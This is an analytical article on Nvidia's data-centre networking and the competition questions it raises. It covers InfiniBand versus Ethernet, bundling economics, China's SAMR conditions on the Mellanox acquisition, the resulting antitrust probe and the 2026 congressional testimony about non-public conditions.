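InfiniBand still has slightly lower latency. In DeepSeek's measurements, a short message between servers on the same switch took 2.8 microseconds over InfiniBand and 3.6 over RoCE. This difference matters more for generating text than for summing gradients.

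Ethernet has had the advantage in network size and cost. In a full-speed network with two layers of *k*-port switches, each lower switch uses half its ports for devices and half for upper switches. Each upper switch can connect to *k* lower ones, so the network can have at most *k*²/2 devices. Zhao and colleagues compared 64-port InfiniBand switches, which allow 2,048 devices, with 128-port Ethernet switches, which allow 8,192. A larger network needs a third layer, which adds switches, cables and delay. Nvidia has since released a 144-port InfiniBand switch, which removes the size disadvantage but not the price difference.

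Rivals have also adopted the main ideas behind Spectrum-X. AMD, Arista, Broadcom, Cisco, Meta, Microsoft and others founded the Ultra Ethernet Consortium in 2023, and Nvidia has since joined. The consortium published its first specification in June 2025. It lets adapters spread one stream over many paths, accept packets out of order and resend only the lost ones. Any company may build equipment to the specification, so customers should eventually be able to combine adapters and switches from different suppliers.

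Broadcom, which makes the switch chips in many other companies' products, offers another method with its Jericho chips. They split up the traffic, spread it evenly over the paths and reassemble it before delivery, so the customer can use ordinary adapters. Broadcom has at times been ahead in raw speed. It began shipping a switch chip with 102.4 terabits per second of capacity in mid-2025, about a year before Nvidia's Spectrum-6 systems reached large sites.

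The largest clouds can also buy Nvidia's GPUs without using either company's networking systems. Amazon has long connected its Nvidia GPU servers with adapters and a protocol of its own design instead of Nvidia's scale-out network. It remains one of Nvidia's biggest customers, and in August 2026 Nvidia announced on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Amazon would deploy another two million GPUs by the middle of fiscal 2029.

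Two of the four premises of the moat argument therefore fail for scale-out networks. Nvidia does not reserve the best links for its own chips, since ConnectX adapters and Spectrum switches also work with other companies' processors. Rivals have also matched its port speeds. But Nvidia does have a strong product. By 2025 it had become one of the leading sellers of data centre Ethernet switches, a few years after InfiniBand had been its main business in AI clusters. Even Meta, which has its own successful network, plans to use more Spectrum-X and BlueField-4, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

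Meta may have chosen Spectrum-X because it works better than the alternatives for some of its clusters, or because it is easier to buy from the company that supplies its GPUs. The dispute over bundling arises from the second possibility.

### Joint design or shutting out rivals

Nvidia argues that GPUs, adapters and switches work better if one company designs them together. Its best example is SHARP, which does arithmetic inside the switch. Mellanox developed it for InfiniBand, and Nvidia later built it into NVSwitch. A single supplier can also test the whole system before delivery, and it can't blame another vendor if the system fails.

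Economists also argue that combined sales can lower prices, because separate sellers ignore the harm that their own high prices do to each other's sales. Suppose that customers would buy 100 − *P* clusters at a total price of *P*, and that the parts cost nothing to make. If one monopolist sells the GPUs and another the network, each maximises its profit by charging about 33, so a cluster costs about 67 and customers buy 33. A single seller of both would charge 50 for a cluster and sell 50. This benefit is probably small here, though, since competition among Ethernet suppliers already limits what they can charge.

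Competitors answer that companies can cooperate without common ownership. GPUDirect RDMA supports their argument, because Nvidia and Mellanox created it as separate companies. Competitors also fear that Nvidia could use its position in GPUs to win network sales it would otherwise lose on price or quality.

A discount can have this effect without any contract that forces customers to buy both. Suppose Nvidia charges $100 for GPUs and $20 for a network, but $108 for the two together. A customer who already wants the GPUs then pays only $8 more for the network. A rival whose equally good network costs $12 to make cannot match that without losing money, though it could undercut the separate price of $20. Some US courts test such offers by subtracting the whole discount from the price of the contested product and checking whether the remainder covers the seller's cost. If Nvidia's network also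 cost $12 to make, this offer would fail the test because $8 is less than $12. Applying the test to Nvidia would require its actual offers and costs.

Scarcity also gives Nvidia influence, because customers who want more GPUs than it can make may buy its network in the hope of earlier delivery, whether or not Nvidia asks them to. Nvidia told investors in November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. It also said that it charges uniform prices and allocates chips first according to whether customers have their sites and funding ready, as 东方财富网 reported. That policy would answer the complaint if Nvidia follows it, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it does.

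Smaller AI clouds are the most exposed. They have less bargaining power than Amazon or Meta, and some depend on Nvidia for financial support as well as chips. Nvidia had $118 billion of guarantees outstanding in November, including backstops for some of these clouds. A customer that relies on a guarantee has reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia, though the guarantee is not evidence of bundling.

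Nvidia would find it difficult to exclude rivals from the network market entirely. Broadcom and Arista sell to cloud companies that also build clusters around their own chips, so they would keep a large market even if every buyer of Nvidia GPUs chose Nvidia's network. Companies that sell only to buyers of Nvidia GPUs are at greater risk, as are AMD and other chipmakers if independent suppliers lose the revenue they need to develop better adapters.

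US and European authorities allowed the Mellanox purchase, and the European Commission attached no conditions. They reviewed it well before the shortage of AI chips, when Mellanox earned about a billion dollars a year. In December 2024, press reports said that the Commission was asking Nvidia's customers and competitors whether it tied GPU sales to networking equipment. Neither the clearance nor the questionnaire is a finding about how Nvidia sells its products now.

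## China's conditions on the Mellanox deal and the antitrust case

China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which reviews mergers and enforces antitrust law, approved the Mellanox purchase only after Nvidia promised, among other things, not to force customers to buy GPUs and network equipment together. The US and European authorities set no conditions. SAMR opened an antitrust case in 2024 based on Nvidia's promises. One of the promises, which SAMR had kept out of its published decision, became a political issue in Washington in December 2026.

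### Why China had a say

Chinese law requires companies to notify SAMR of a merger if they sell enough in China, wherever they are based. In 2019 the threshold required, among other things, that at least two of the companies each have sales of 400 million yuan (about $58 million) in China. Mellanox's sales there were far higher, at $372 million in 2019, more than a quarter of its revenue, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia’s China Deal Kept From U.S. Investors Raises National Security Questions* (2026), which retells a CBS News investigation.

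SAMR could make business in China very difficult for a company that ignored it, even though it could not stop an American company from buying an Israeli one. The American chipmaker Qualcomm gave up its purchase of the Dutch company NXP in 2018 after waiting about 18 months for China's approval.

Nvidia notified SAMR of the deal in April 2019, and SAMR took until August to accept the filing and start its review. Chinese law allowed 180 days from then. In February 2020, days before the deadline, the companies withdrew the notification and filed again, which restarted the 180 days. SAMR approved the deal on 16 April. Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), an analysis by an American law firm, says that many observers had expected a longer wait because the deal was politically sensitive.

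### What SAMR feared

Nvidia and Mellanox did not compete with each other, so the merger removed no rival from any market. SAMR objected on a different ground, which lawyers call conglomerate effects. A company that dominates one product can use it to win sales of another that the same customers need. SAMR found that both companies were already very strong:

| Market | Company | World share | Share in China |
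|---|---|---|---|
| GPU accelerators | Nvidia | 90–95% | 95–100% |
| Specialised network interconnects | Mellanox | 55–60% | 80–85% |
| High-speed Ethernet adapters | Mellanox | 60–65% | 65–70% |

According to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal* (2026), SAMR named four ways the merged company could abuse this strength. It could refuse to supply customers, force them to buy bundles, make its products work badly with rivals' equipment, or exploit secrets that rivals had shared with it. A maker of network cards, for example, has to tell Nvidia about an unreleased product to make sure it works with Nvidia's GPUs.

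The European Commission considered much the same danger but cleared the deal in December 2019 after a first-phase review, the shorter of its two procedures. Akin Gump says that SAMR has been more willing than other major authorities to act on conglomerate theories. Caixin's *Beijing Puts Strings on Approval for Nvidia’s $6.9 Billion Deal* (2020) also reported concern that Mellanox equipment would come under US export restrictions once an American company owned it, a worry for Chinese customers but not European ones.

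### The seven conditions

SAMR imposed only behavioural conditions, which are promises about future conduct, and did not order either company to sell a business. It published five of these conditions.

Nvidia may not force customers in China to buy GPUs and Mellanox equipment together, or stop them from buying either one separately. Ni's *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查* (2024), a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, adds that Nvidia may not give customers who buy separately worse service, prices or software functions. This goes further than a ban on tying. The discount in the earlier example doesn't force anyone to buy the network, but it arguably discriminates on price against customers who buy the network alone.

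Nvidia must keep selling GPU accelerators and Mellanox equipment in China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It must also let customers stockpile up to a year's worth. Akin Gump says SAMR had never imposed a stockpiling condition before, and believes it imposed this one partly with future US export restrictions in mind.

**Interoperability in both directions.** Nvidia's GPUs must work with other companies' network equipment, and Mellanox's equipment must work with other companies' accelerators.

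Nvidia must keep Mellanox's commitments to open-source some communication software, including the code for collective operations such as all-reduce. Customers who have the code can keep using and changing it even if Nvidia can no longer support them.

**Protection of rivals' information.** Nvidia must store other manufacturers' confidential information separately and sign agreements to protect it. Akin Gump reads the condition as also requiring Nvidia to keep its GPU and interconnect teams completely apart, which would be hard to reconcile with Nvidia's case for designing GPUs and interconnects together. There would be no such conflict under a narrower reading that lets the teams cooperate as long as they don't pass on rivals' secrets.

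SAMR withheld the last two conditions as confidential. Akin Gump knew of no earlier Chinese merger decision with redactions. It guessed that the reason was national security, since some of Mellanox's supercomputing customers probably had military connections. It also mentioned a rumour that SAMR had discussed keeping the two companies' research and development separate.

Nvidia could ask SAMR to lift the conditions after six years, a period that ended in April 2026. The conditions stay in force unless SAMR decides that competition in the market justifies lifting them. There is no public sign that Nvidia has applied.

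### Export controls against the supply promise

In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips in China without a licence, a restriction Chinese customers had feared. A year later it also barred the H800, which Nvidia had been selling there instead. Nvidia had promised Beijing that it would keep supplying GPUs, but American law now forbade it to supply many of them. Its filings acknowledged both obligations, according to China Money Network.

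Whether Nvidia broke its promise depends on what "non-discriminatory" means. Arguably, a seller discriminates only when it chooses to treat similar customers differently. Nvidia did not choose the export rules, and it had a commercial incentive to sell as much in China as it could. The stockpiling condition supports this reading, because customers would have had little need for a right to build up reserves if SAMR had expected Nvidia to supply China regardless of American law.

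The case against Nvidia starts from the wording of its promise to continue supply, since Chinese customers then received weaker chips than customers elsewhere, or none. Nvidia made the promise in 2020, when lawyers already expected tighter export rules, so it arguably accepted the risk of being unable to keep it. Chinese authorities also have little reason to let a foreign government's restrictions excuse a breach of Chinese law.

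SAMR appears to have taken this second view seriously, since Nvidia told investors in its February 2025 annual report that Chinese regulators were investigating whether the company's compliance with US export controls discriminated unfairly against customers in China.

### The probe and the preliminary finding

On 9 December 2024, SAMR announced that it was investigating Nvidia for suspected violations of the Anti-Monopoly Law and the 2020 decision. The United States had tightened its chip export controls a week earlier, and Donald Trump was about to return to the presidency. *Nvidia slapped with a Chinese antitrust probe as Beijing collects ‘bargaining chips’* (Lim, 2024) linked the probe to Trump's return. Nvidia told Caixin that it "competes on merit".

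On 15 September 2025, SAMR said that its preliminary investigation had found violations of the law and of the 2020 decision, and that it would investigate further. The announcement came on the second day of trade talks between American and Chinese officials in Madrid, and Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) described it as a surprise. Nvidia's shares fell more than 2% before the American markets opened.

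JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* notes that SAMR did not say which conditions Nvidia had breached. Which ones it breached matters a great deal for the moat argument, because a finding that Nvidia had forced Chinese customers to buy its networking products would be the first official evidence that it uses its GPUs to sell them. If the breach was instead that Nvidia had stopped supplying advanced chips, the finding would mostly be a complaint about American law.

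The possible penalty is also uncertain. JURIST lists fines, restrictions on business and forced sales of assets. Under the Anti-Monopoly Law as amended in 2022, the maximum fine is 10% of the previous year's sales if the violation harms or may harm competition, and 5 million yuan (about $700,000) otherwise. In especially serious cases, SAMR can multiply the fine by two to five.

A summary attached to Caixin's *China Escalates Antitrust Scrutiny of Nvidia Over Mellanox Deal* (2025) put the maximum fine at $578.5 million, or $2.9 billion in a particularly serious case. These figures use Nvidia's Chinese revenue of about $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023, which is probably too early a year. Using the $17.1 billion Nvidia reported from China in the year to January 2025, the maximum would be about $1.7 billion, or $8.6 billion in a particularly serious case. Both calculations count only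 Chinese sales, as China did when it fined Qualcomm in 2015, although the law does not explicitly exclude other sales.

### The truce

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a trade truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. According to the White House's summary of the deal, published two days later, China will end its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain, including antitrust cases. The summary does not name Nvidia, but that description fits the case against it.

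SAMR appears not to have announced a final decision, a fine or a formal end to the case since then. The best evidence comes from Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, who told congressional investigators in December 2026 that he understood China had dropped or paused the probe. This matches the American account of the truce, but it does not show whether SAMR has closed the case or could resume it.

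### Teter's testimony

The Mellanox deal came up on 2 December, when two House committees interviewed Teter under oath as part of a congressional investigation into how Nvidia chips reach China.

That evening John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, said in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) that Nvidia had made "a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party" and had promised not to "onshore critical technology to the United States" in exchange for approval of the deal. He did not say which technology this covered or whether the promise still applied. The promise's connection to the 2020 decision was also unclear at first. ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026) noted that Reuters could not establish whether the promise was one of the two confidential conditions.

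Teter's own description, in the transcript the committees released on 7 December, is narrower. Teter described a non-public condition to keep Mellanox's staffing and engineering at similar levels, with audits to check compliance. ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that this concession is redacted in the documents and that it kept the engineers in Israel, where Nvidia had already planned to leave them. Teter gave some of the details from memory, and SAMR has not published the text. It is also unclear whether the testimony covers both withheld conditions or only one.

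According to Associated Press' *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026), Teter also said that Chinese regulators did not want Nvidia to "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" that Chinese customers could no longer buy. The location of engineers matters because US export rules apply most directly to American products and technology. In 2020 an American semiconductor expert told Caixin that Mellanox's products might escape the restrictions because they were developed in Israel. That protection is weaker now because the United States has extended its rules to many foreign chips designed or made with American technology.

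Moolenaar's wording and Teter's are compatible, since a promise to keep engineering in Israel is also a promise not to move it to America. The conditions were only partly secret, because SAMR announced in 2020 that it was withholding the content of two of them. Teter also rejected the word "confidential": "I would say non-public, not confidential from you all." Huang gave the Senate Banking Committee a similar answer on 3 December. Shalev (2026) reports in *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America* that Huang said Nvidia had wanted to keep the engineers in Israel and had grown from 2,500 people there at the time of the purchase to about 7,000. The growth supports the claim that Nvidia wanted to stay, but it does not show that Nvidia could have moved the engineers elsewhere.

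### What CBS reported about chip purchases

CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* (2026) makes a stronger accusation. It reports that the 2020 agreement helped state-controlled Chinese companies get around US export controls and buy thousands of Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia told investors about the agreement only after more than three years. CBS bases this on Chinese corporate and government filings, and China Money Network describes three of the cases:

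- Greattown, whose majority owner is a Chinese state fund, disclosed in May 2024 that it had built a cluster of an estimated 1,000 H800s with Nvidia and Mellanox networking.
- A buyer in Shanghai installed hundreds more H800s with Mellanox equipment in November 2023. The contract, worth at least $18 million, dated from September, and delivery came just after the ban on the H800 took effect.
- Hangjin Technology, which the Wuhan city government controls, signed a non-binding five-year agreement in 2024 to use Nvidia's latest chips with Mellanox equipment.

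These cases show that state-linked companies used the two products together after the ban, but not that anyone broke the law. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until late 2023, and the filings do not include the date the chips entered the country. Nvidia says it has always complied with export rules. The agreement's role is also doubtful, because Nvidia wanted to sell to China anyway and the supply condition had been public since 2020. CBS's point about disclosure is stronger, since an investor would have wanted to know early that Nvidia had an obligation to Beijing that American law might prevent it from meeting.

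Two former National Security Council officials objected to the arrangement itself. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the council, said a deal giving China leverage over Nvidia is a security problem for the United States. David Feith called it "perverse" for American companies to accept Beijing's demands quietly while attacking US restrictions in public. Moolenaar and Brian Mast, who chairs the other committee, called for further investigation and stronger export controls when they published the transcript in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026). Vice President JD Vance also urged Congress to strengthen the controls, but stressed that Huang was not under federal investigation.

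American critics accuse Nvidia of promising China too much, while SAMR accuses it of failing to keep its promises.

### Antitrust enforcement or bargaining

The legal explanation of SAMR's case deserves more credit than it got in much of the American coverage. SAMR put its concerns in writing in 2020, years before AI chips became a subject of trade talks. Those concerns were reasonable and similar to the ones behind the European Commission's later questions to Nvidia's customers. Nvidia did stop supplying some products that it had promised to supply. Other companies also faced closer attention. *蛇年回顾* (2026), a review by the British law firm Slaughter and May, says that Chinese authorities monitored merger conditions more closely in 2025, blocked two deals and ordered the companies in a third to undo it. It also says that investigations involving foreign companies became more prominent, which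 fits either explanation.

The timing favours the bargaining explanation. SAMR opened the case a week after new US export controls and announced its finding during trade talks, and two such overlaps are less likely to be a coincidence than one. It never said publicly what Nvidia had done wrong, which left the finding easy to withdraw. The truce is the strongest evidence, if the White House described it correctly, because a government that mainly wanted to protect Chinese customers from bundling would have little reason to give up the case in return for trade concessions.

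Both explanations can be true, since a regulator with a plausible complaint can still choose when to pursue or suspend it. The available evidence suggests that the 2020 conditions gave SAMR a real legal basis, and that SAMR used it largely in response to trade policy. SAMR could change that assessment by publishing a decision that named the breached condition and described what Nvidia did to its customers. SAMR can open another case until it lifts the conditions, whatever the outcome of this one.
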